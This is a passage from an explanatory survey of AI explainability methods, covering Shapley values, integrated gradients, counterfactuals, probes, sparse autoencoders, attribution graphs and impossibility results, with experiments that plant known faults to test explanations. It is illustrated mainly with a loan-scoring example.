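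Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose a solution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user picks a baseline input, such as a black image, or an applicant with no debts. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way. For feature *i*, with real input *x*, baseline *x′* and model *F*:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

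Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the debt example, the path crosses the range where risk was rising, so that increase is attributed to the debt. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

The loan model has a gradient only if its inputs can take values between "yes" and "no". One formula that fits all four rows of the table is F = 10 + 10a + 20b + 20ab, where *a* stands for low income and *b* for the missed payment. Along the path, both inputs equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for income is 10 + 20α, which averages 20, and the gradient for the missed payment is 20 + 20α, which averages 30. These averages match the Shapley values.

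They don't always match. If the last term were 20a²b, the formula would still fit the same four rows, but the attributions would be 23.3 and 26.7. Integrated gradients therefore depends on how the model behaves on inputs between the baseline and the real one, such as an applicant with half a missed payment. These in-between values make little sense for yes-or-no facts but more sense for the brightness of a pixel.

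Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree. A model outputs the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

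In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this is enough to come within 5% of the true value, and describes the choice of baseline as an open research question. With a black baseline, for example, black pixels in the image don't differ from the baseline and so can never get any credit, even if the image shows a black cat.

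Sundararajan and colleagues also require two networks with identical outputs to receive identical attributions. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, but DeepLIFT, a faster method that compares the activations inside a network with those for a reference input, does not. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) showed that the claim holds under four other sets of conditions. Such results help users choose between methods, but other reasonable conditions may favour a different method.

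### Counterfactual explanations

All three methods so far assign each feature a share of the result. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have produced a different decision. For the loan applicant, removing the missed payment alone lowers the risk to 20%, and the lender would approve her. Raising her income alone lowers it only to 30%, and the lender would still refuse her. The counterfactual is therefore "If you had not missed a payment, you would have got the loan."

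This explanation doesn't mention income, although income received 20 of the 50 points in the Shapley calculation. If the lender told her that low income was one of its two main reasons, she might find a better-paid job and reapply, and the lender would refuse her again. But the counterfactual alone could make her wrongly think that her income made no difference.

With two yes-or-no features, anyone can find the answer by trying every combination. For larger models, Wachter and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant, by looking for the altered file *x′* that minimises

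λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where *y′* is the desired output and *d* is the distance from the real file *x*. The number λ sets how strongly the search penalises missing the desired output. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough.

To measure the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, and adding up the results. They measure variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000. The median is £30,000, and the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, so the median distance is £10,000. Raising the third applicant's income to £45,000 then adds 1.5 to *d*. The standard deviation, a more common measure, would be about £25,000 here, mostly because of the applicant who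 earns £90,000.

This distance also tends to produce explanations that change few features. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then searched for what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search set race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, to meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search returned previous grade averages as high as 8.4 and as low as −1.6. With the distance based on the median, it did not change the earlier grades and produced answers such as an exam score of 34.0.

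For the Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the changes that would alter the output.

They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which the computer can find by starting the search from different random points. The loan applicant can't undo a missed payment, so she might prefer to know that a smaller loan would have been approved, if the model took the amount into account. The search treats the features as independent, so it may propose a higher income with everything else unchanged. But she would have to change jobs to earn more, and a new job might count against her.

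### Explaining a whole model

One way to explain a whole model is permutation importance, which measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. The analyst takes a set of past cases with known outcomes, shuffles one feature among them so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures the model's error again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio:

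model reliance = error after shuffling / error before shuffling

A ratio of 2 means the error doubles without the real values, and a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance if a model treats a feature as a sign of higher risk when it is really a sign of lower risk.

Fisher and colleagues stress that this describes one model, and that equally accurate models may rely on different features. If a lender records both annual and monthly income, one model might use only annual income and another only monthly income. Annual income would look essential in the first model and useless in the second, although both make the same decisions. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the highest and lowest reliance on a feature among all models of a certain type that predict well.

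Researchers can use this range to learn about a model they cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, by studying models that predicted its scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one of the models they studied relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

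Another approach is to approximate the whole model with a readable one. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) does this with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The method estimates what typical inputs look like, generates new ones and runs the original model on them. It then picks the question that best separates the model's outputs, and repeats the process for each branch using new inputs that belong to that branch. Without these, the lower branches would depend on only a few real cases.

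They tested the tree's fidelity, meaning how closely it agrees with the original model on new cases, whether or not either is right. Their model of diabetes risk scored only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so even a tree that matched it perfectly would have described a weak predictor. They also extracted ten trees from this model to see how much they varied. With 2,000 generated inputs at each branch, two trees shared an average of 52% of their questions, and with 20,000 they shared 67%. This was much more overlap than an older method produced, but a regulator who asked for an explanation twice might still receive two noticeably different trees.

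High average agreement can also hide differences between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared how well surrogates matched the original models for different subgroups and found accuracy gaps of up to 13.5%. The gaps remained even when the original models were trained on data with equal numbers of people from each group.

A third approach is to compute Shapley values for many individual decisions and combine them. The usual summary is a bar chart showing the average size of each feature's effect, regardless of direction. Lundberg and colleagues argue that this is a better foundation than a single approximation of the whole model, because each value is faithful to one decision. But the averages can hide a rule that rarely applies but has a large effect when it does.

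Suppose a lender's model adds 40 points to the risk of everyone from one small postcode, where 1% of applicants live. Length of residence moves every applicant's risk by 2 points. If the attributions compare each person with a fixed baseline applicant from another postcode, the average effect of the postcode is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 points, so the bar chart shows it with one-fifth the effect of length of residence. Yet among 100,000 applicants, the postcode rule gives 1,000 people 40 extra points, enough to turn almost any approval into a refusal. Two points would change the decision only for people already close to the threshold.

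The other two approaches would probably miss the rule as well. A surrogate tree that left it out could still agree with the model on 99% of applicants. Permutation importance could give the postcode a ratio of exactly 1 if the people who live there default no more often than anyone else. After shuffling, the model would add the 40 points to different applicants, but the points were just as unjustified for the original ones, so the total error would stay the same.

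Lundberg and colleagues solve this by drawing a dot for every person instead of a bar for every feature. The postcode would then show up as a small cluster of dots far to the right. They tried this on a model that predicted deaths over twenty years among 14,407 Americans, and found that several medical test results had little effect on average but a very large effect for a few people. For an assessor, a list of the largest individual effects may be as important as a list of the largest averages. The plot can reveal the postcode rule only if the sample includes people to whom the rule applies.

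The same calculation can divide up a model's error instead of its output, which helps after release. Lundberg and colleagues applied it to a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. The feature for general anaesthesia suddenly began to add to the error for some procedures, which led them to a temporary configuration fault in the electronic records that nobody had noticed.

None of these methods traces a rule back to the data it came from, so developers look for influential instances to do that. McDermid and colleagues describe the direct method, which is to delete a training example, retrain the model and see what changes. This is impractical for large data sets, so researchers usually estimate the effect mathematically without retraining. A lender could use such a method to find out whether its rule about recent movers came mainly from one careless branch.

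### Looking inside language models

Attribution methods also work on language models in principle. A researcher can delete a word from the user's request and measure how the probability of the model's next word changes. But a long request may contain thousands of words that depend on each other, and the result shows only which words mattered, not what the model did with them. Researchers with access to the model can look for that in its activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that represent each word or part of a word at each layer. Later layers calculate with these lists.

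The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read one particular fact from the activations. To build one, researchers collect texts for which they know the answer, for example requests written by customers who are over or under 60. They run the language model on these texts, record the activations *h* at one layer, and train a formula such as

probability = σ(w · h + b)

where *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about the customer's age.

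A model might not use the information that a probe finds in it. People who write about their grandchildren are often over 60, so a probe can guess a writer's age from a network's representation of grandchildren, even if the network never computes age. Researchers usually keep probes simple because a powerful probe may work out the answer itself from clues that the model never combined.

Steering tests whether an internal representation affects the output. Researchers choose a direction *v* in the space of activations, often by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for another. While the model is running, they add *cv* to its activations, where the number *c* sets the strength, and observe how the output changes. If adding a direction for "over 60" makes a financial chatbot recommend safer investments, the representation can influence its advice, but this doesn't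 prove that it did so in an earlier conversation. Adding a very large vector may also produce activations that never occur in normal use, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding vectors of the same size in random directions.

Both tools require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a way to find candidates without such a list. Single numbers in the activations are hard to interpret, because one number may be high for several unrelated subjects. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of features from a much longer list, with only a few features active at a time:

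f = ReLU(Wh + b), and ĥ = Vf + c

The first step calculates the strength *f* of each feature, using ReLU to replace negative values with zero. The second step rebuilds the activations from those strengths. In the standard form, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, which penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many features.

The features come without names, so researchers or another language model read the texts on which a feature is most active and suggest a label. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models that was active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This was stronger evidence for the label than the list of texts, but few labels get such a clear test. Some information is also lost because the activations rebuilt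 from the features never match the originals exactly. A longer list of features may split one concept into several.

An attribution graph shows how such features affect one another as the model produces a particular output. Researchers first replace parts of the network with a more readable version built from features. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. They then delete the weak connections and group similar features, which leaves a diagram of the steps the model appears to have taken.

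In a well-known example that Anthropic published in 2025, a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contained a route from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", along with a more direct route between the two. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence for the intermediate step than the graph alone.

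The graph still describes the replacement model, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here too. Where the replacement differs from the original, the graph includes an error term that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, and sometimes that choice is what needs explaining.

More recently, researchers have started training language models to translate activations into ordinary language. They insert activations from the model under study into a second model, together with a question such as "What is this text about?", and train the second model on cases where they know the answer. An investigator can then ask any question without needing a separate probe for each fact. However, the second model may give a fluent, plausible answer even when it can't read the activations. Researchers can test an answer as they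 would a label, by changing the activations and checking whether the output of the model under study changes as the answer would suggest.

### The chain of thought as a self-report

A chain of thought requires no calculation after the decision, and it can cover the many steps an agent takes. If an agent deletes a customer's file, its chain of thought may include the plan that led to the deletion.

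A language model's chain of thought can affect its answer because the model generates each word based on everything it has written so far. For example, a number calculated in the chain of thought can determine the answer. A researcher can test this by changing the number and letting the model continue. If the answer changes, it depended on that step. But much of the computation behind each word never appears in the text, and the chain of thought may omit things that affect the answer.

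An explanation that a model writes after its answer is weaker evidence of how it reached that answer, since the explanation can't have influenced it. In Anthropic's 2025 research, a Claude model added 36 and 59 correctly and, when asked how, described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. That description was a correct way to add the numbers and probably resembled many explanations in its training data, but the attribution graph showed that the model had used a different method. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, another determined that the last digit had to be 5, and the model combined the two.

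These methods also require different kinds of access to the model. A lender that rents a language model from another company can usually change the input and see how the output changes. It may see a chain of thought, although some companies show customers only a summary. It needs the model's weights to run a probe, steer the model or draw an attribution graph, so for these methods it depends on the company that built the model.

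## What mathematical proofs show about the limits of explanations

Faster computers would solve some problems with explanation methods, such as the years of processor time that some Shapley values need, but others would remain even if every calculation were exact and instant. Researchers have proved several results about these remaining problems since 2020, though some of the results cover fewer cases than the papers' titles suggest.

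### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Suppose that two lenders each calculate a risk score from a single number *x*, the applicant's debt in units of £10,000:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 5x − 4x²

An applicant who owes £10,000 (x = 1) gets a score of 1 from both lenders. Both explain the score with integrated gradients, which adds up the changes in output between a baseline and the real input, and both use zero debt as the baseline. The attributions are f(1) − f(0) = 1 and g(1) − g(0) = 1, so both lenders give her the same explanation. But if her debt rises to £11,000 (x = 1.1), her score rises to 1.1 under *f* and falls to 0.66 under *g*. If she pays off £1,000 instead, her score improves to 0.9 under *f* and worsens to 1.26 under *g*.

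Shapley values would not help, because any method whose credits add up to the whole difference must give all of it to the only feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, extend the problem to models with many features. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the credits Φ₁ to Φ_d of the *d* features satisfy

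Φ₁ + … + Φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where E[f(X)] is the average output over a set of baseline inputs, or simply the output for a single baseline. Linearity matters here for models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must then get the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem treats an explanation as evidence in a test. An assessor sees only the attributions and has to decide whether the model shows behaviour A near the input (say, the score rises with debt) or behaviour B (it falls). Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model with behaviour A, and specificity is the lowest for any model with behaviour B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

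sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

An assessor who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would also reach 1.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with any behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. Given one model with behaviour A and another with behaviour B, one can then change the second far from the input until both have the same attributions. The assessor must answer "A" with the same probability *p* in both cases, so sensitivity is at most *p* and specificity at most 1 − *p*.

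This worst-case result does not show how often trained models behave like *g*, and it no longer holds if the assessor knows enough about the model. For example, an assessor who knew that the score was a linear function of debt could infer from the attribution of 1 that paying off debt would help.

### What one explanation reveals about the rest of a model

The plain gradient is not a complete method, and it does distinguish the two lenders: at x = 1 it is 1 for *f* and −3 for *g*. But *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a different limit that applies to gradients as well. The researchers start with all the models a lender might be using that would give the applicant her score. Her explanation rules out some of these. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining models, as a group, are less able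 than the original group to fit random labels, a standard measure of how varied a group of models is.

This is a stricter demand than faithfulness. "Your score is 55 because the model's output was 55" is faithful but rules out nothing. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if we know only that the model's output changes smoothly. SHAP values are uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree, but they become informative if we also know the tree is shallow. A complex model might, for example, follow a straight line closely but have tiny, steep wiggles, and the gradient at the applicant's file would then describe a wiggle rather than the overall trend.

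Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful explanations for every individual decision must already be simple, and their theorems are a first version of that claim. They also write that explanations of single decisions by complex models provide no tangible information, and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. This seems too strong. A counterfactual can be true and useful to one applicant even if it reveals nothing about anyone else, so their standard suits a regulator better than an applicant.

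They propose that developers disclose more about the model, such as a limit on how sharply its output can change. Suppose the lender guarantees that a £1,000 change in debt never changes the estimated risk by more than 2 percentage points. If an applicant's estimated risk is 55 percent and the threshold is 50 percent, the applicant then knows that paying off less than £2,500 can't be enough.

Outsiders would still have to trust the lender's explanations and guarantees. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors who can only collect decisions and their explanations and check them for consistency. When a model has many inputs, these auditors can need an enormous number of decisions, because each explanation may apply to very few people. If an applicant's explanation applies to one person in 100,000 and the applicant compares it with those of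 999 others, the chance that it also applies to any of them is only about 1%.

### Correlated inputs and the choice of baseline

An attribution compares an applicant with other people, and when inputs are correlated, the result depends heavily on which people are chosen. Suppose a score rises by one point for every £1,000 of debt and uses no other input. An applicant owes £20,000, and the average across all applicants is £15,000, so compared with that average her debt adds 5 points. But people with higher incomes borrow more, and applicants with her income owe £25,000 on average. Compared with them, her debt lowers her score by 5 points. If debt and income were unrelated, both averages would be £15,000 and the two comparisons would agree.

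The two versions of SHAP from the previous section therefore disagree here. The version most used in practice, which Günther and colleagues call interventional SHAP, treats features as independent. It gives debt 5 points and income 0. The original version, observational SHAP, compares the applicant with people who share her known features. Debt contributes 5 points if it comes first and −5 if it comes after income, so its credit is 0. Income contributes 10 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes after debt, so it gets all 5 points of credit, even though the model does not use it.

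Neither calculation contains a mistake, because they answer different questions. A lender that reports either one should say which comparison it made.

Even a correct account of what a model computes can mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. For example, a clinic may weigh its patients dressed and record the weight of their clothes separately. A good model of diabetes risk would subtract the clothes' weight from the total, so that weight gets a sizeable attribution although it doesn't cause or predict diabetes. The attribution correctly describes the model, but a doctor who read it as a list of risk factors would wrongly include the weight of a patient's clothes.

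Correlation also means that a lender can train equally good models that rely on different features, as Fisher and colleagues found. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive a short impossibility result from this. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, while the next produces one that relies mostly on the debt-to-income ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of them or declare a tie.

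In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings of this kind. They recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average would suit a regulator who wants to know what a lender's next model is likely to rely on. It would be a poor explanation for the refused applicant, because only one model refused her and the average might not describe any of the retrained models.

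### Several internal accounts of one network

Researchers who study a network's internals might hope to avoid such choices by finding out what the network does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual standards of evidence lead to a single answer. They trained a tiny network on XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A program can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and then exclude the case where both are, or it can check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

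The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit, meaning any part of the network that might compute XOR by itself. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in 535.8 ways. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

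The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, possibly because it left the network less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ drastically from these small networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

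Two more recent papers suggest that it does not disappear entirely. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in a language model. A large model has so many connections that different sets of them add up to nearly the same internal result, and if the model's answer scores well above the others, the small remaining difference does not change the output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

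These findings appear to conflict, since a wide margin should leave more room for alternative circuits. They may still be compatible, because the proof concerns circuits anywhere in the model, while the measurements concern subsets of one group of neurons. Either way, an experiment showing that one circuit is sufficient does not rule out others.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model, so several can be acceptable at once. That is reasonable for prediction, but less reassuring for an engineer who disables the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour, because the model might produce the same behaviour through another circuit.

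### Short explanations and exact ones

Rudin's objection that a simple explanation must be wrong somewhere has a formal counterpart in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025). Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the model *f*, and K(g) the same for an explanation *g* that also predicts outputs. For some constant *c* that depends only on the programming language,

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

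If *g* agreed with *f* everywhere, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, contradicting the assumption that *f* requires a longer one. The theorem sets no minimum on how often they disagree, so a short explanation might be wrong about one applicant in ten or one in ten million. The theorem also concerns the shortest possible program for *f*, which may be far smaller than the file of weights. No general procedure can calculate that program's length, so the theorem does not help determine whether a particular network has a short exact description.

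A counting argument shows that most possible decision rules have no short description. An application form with ten yes-or-no questions can be filled in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules for approving or refusing applications. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, so at most one rule in 8 million has a description that short. The rest mostly look like arbitrary lists of answers. Training favours patterns, so real models are not a random sample of these rules.

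Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation with how well the system performs. Apart from small terms, they prove that

expected log-perplexity + L ≥ E[C(Y | X)]

Log-perplexity measures how poorly the system predicts correct outputs, and L is the length of a completely faithful explanation. C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output *Y* from the input *X*. In a complex environment, C(Y | X) is large, so either the system performs badly or a completely faithful explanation is long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful.

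The inequality is much weaker for simple decisions than this conclusion suggests. The shortest program for an output can't be much longer than the output. A generated image may take millions of bits, but "approved" or "refused" takes only one, so the inequality barely constrains the explanation for the loan model.

Exact explanations can also take too long to find. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever else is true of her. In the earlier two-input model, the missed payment is a sufficient reason for refusal, because the lender refuses anyone who has missed one, whatever their income. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The problem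 is harder still for neural networks, because even checking one proposed reason means searching through all possible values of the other inputs.

Less demanding explanations are easier to compute. For a decision tree, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed, though a shorter one may exist. It can also quickly find the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision, but this task is again NP-hard for neural networks.

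Exact Shapley values can also be intractable to calculate. If the features are independent, calculating them is as hard as calculating the model's average output, according to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020). Both calculations are intractable even for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. If a lender instead uses its actual records as the reference population, calculating Shapley values is also intractable in general, including for decision trees. These are again worst cases, and exact values are easy to calculate for a model with ten features.

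### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

If explanations of complex models are inexact, hard to check and sometimes slow to compute, organisations could avoid them by using models that people can read, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. She adds that such models make wrong inputs easier to notice. A typing error among the many inputs to COMPAS may go unseen, but a defendant can easily check the inputs to a rule that uses only age and past crimes.

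Rudin argues that simple models need not predict less accurately than complex ones. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and if that group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She accepts that finding it can take a lot of work and computing time, but an organisation does that work only once, before release. She also thinks that companies have little reason to look, because they can sell a secret model and don't bear the consequences of its mistakes. She therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

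Günther and colleagues' conjecture supports her argument. If only simple models allow informative explanations of every decision, a lender that needs such explanations may as well start with a simple model.

Rudin's critics answer that some tasks have no simple model of comparable accuracy. They are clearly right about writing text or generating images. Suzuki and Wang's inequality gives a reason, because a readable model would be a short and completely faithful explanation of itself. But most of Rudin's cases are decisions about loans, bail and the like, where the output is a single number or a yes or no, and the inequality rules out almost nothing. A lender has to try a simple model to find out whether it can predict default as well as a complex one.

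It is less clear whether a readable model could work for medical images. The output may be a yes or no, but the input is a million pixels, none of which means anything alone. No theorem rules out a readable model that detects tumours as well as a neural network does, and failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists if few people have looked. Rudin's reporting requirement therefore seems useful, because it would make a company that prefers the complex model look for a readable one.

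### What is impossible, what is unsolved, and what testing can settle

If the assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues hold, no future method that is complete and linear can guarantee better-than-chance answers to the questions they define. It is also impossible to write a much shorter description that matches a model on every input. But nobody has proved that the models in use are among the bad cases, or that explanations of large networks must stay ambiguous. Stricter standards might leave fewer acceptable explanations of a network's internals. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

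A person with a specific question can often avoid these difficulties by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and evaluating the model directly, which can work better than attribution. For *f* and *g*, one extra run at x = 0.9 shows the applicant whether paying off £1,000 would help. A lender can check in the same way whether the model would have approved this refused application with a different address.

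Questions about many people can be answered the same way, with more runs of the model. Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of applicants would get a different decision if only their postcode were changed. Running the model twice for each of about 9,600 randomly chosen applicants is enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is.

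Such a test can settle only the specific question it was designed for. Changing the postcode, for example, shows whether the model uses that field, but another input may carry much of the same information. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that no post-hoc method can certify fair reasoning from observed data without assumptions about causes. Random tests can also miss rare behaviour. If the regulator tests 3,000 random applications and finds no fault, it can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about one application in 1,000, but a lender with a million applicants could still be treating several hundred of them wrongly.

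## Experiments with planted faults

A regulator can test whether postcode affects a model's decision by running the model twice with different postcodes, but only if somebody has thought to check postcode. Explanations are supposed to help find faults that nobody has thought of yet. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer to check an explanation against, so researchers put a known fault into a model and see whether explanations reveal it. This is the closest controlled test of an assessor's task.

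### Explanations of models that have learned nothing

The simplest way to plant a fault is to erase what a model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image and marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards, and redrew the map after each step. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, which left it able only to guess on new images.

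If a map looks the same after this treatment, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. Maps based on the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients inside the network and produces sharper maps, barely changed when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a model.

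In the integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the plus and minus signs of the attributions lost their relation to the original ones almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. Someone judging the map by eye could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

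Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some of these failures may come from the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained and an untrained network might both respond to it, and their similar maps could both be right. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map was known. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group. Guided backpropagation correctly highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

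They still agree that an explanation has to depend on the model. They defend the use of guided backpropagation for images that contain something irrelevant. But when the image shows a single centred object, an assessor still couldn't tell from the map whether the network had learned anything.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) ran a similar check on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can label. Automated scores for how well the labels fit were similar whether the model's weights were trained or random. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

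Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the autoencoders find the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some active in about one example in 16 and others in as few as one in 300,000. Four common designs all reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the frequent features and missed the rare ones, so they may be poor at revealing a behaviour that a model seldom shows.

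They then trained autoencoders on two real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' components at or near their random starting values. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's outputs, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. Training could still turn one version's feature directions by up to about 37 degrees, so that version had some room to learn. The scores may therefore be weaker evidence against the autoencoders than against the tests that researchers use to approve them.

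### Shortcuts planted in X-rays

A model that has learned a shortcut is a more realistic test case for explanations than one that has learned nothing. In one real case, a model trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted comparable faults in models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

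A model counted as faulty only if adding the signal to a new image switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

The faulty hand model's attribution maps did point to the tag on tagged X-rays, which an assessor who already suspected the tag would inspect. The researchers compared the maps with an ideal one that marks only the tag. Four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity, where the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high.

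Maps of sound models also highlighted the tag. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's maps scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so an assessor with only these maps would have had slightly more reason to suspect the sound model.

An assessor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. For such images, the researchers compared the maps of faulty and sound hand models. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. The researchers conclude that the methods would not reveal an unknown shortcut. On their own scale, though, scores below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the four methods did produce different maps for the two kinds of model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. A difference between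 maps only helps an assessor who has a sound model for comparison, and even then, two sound models might produce different maps.

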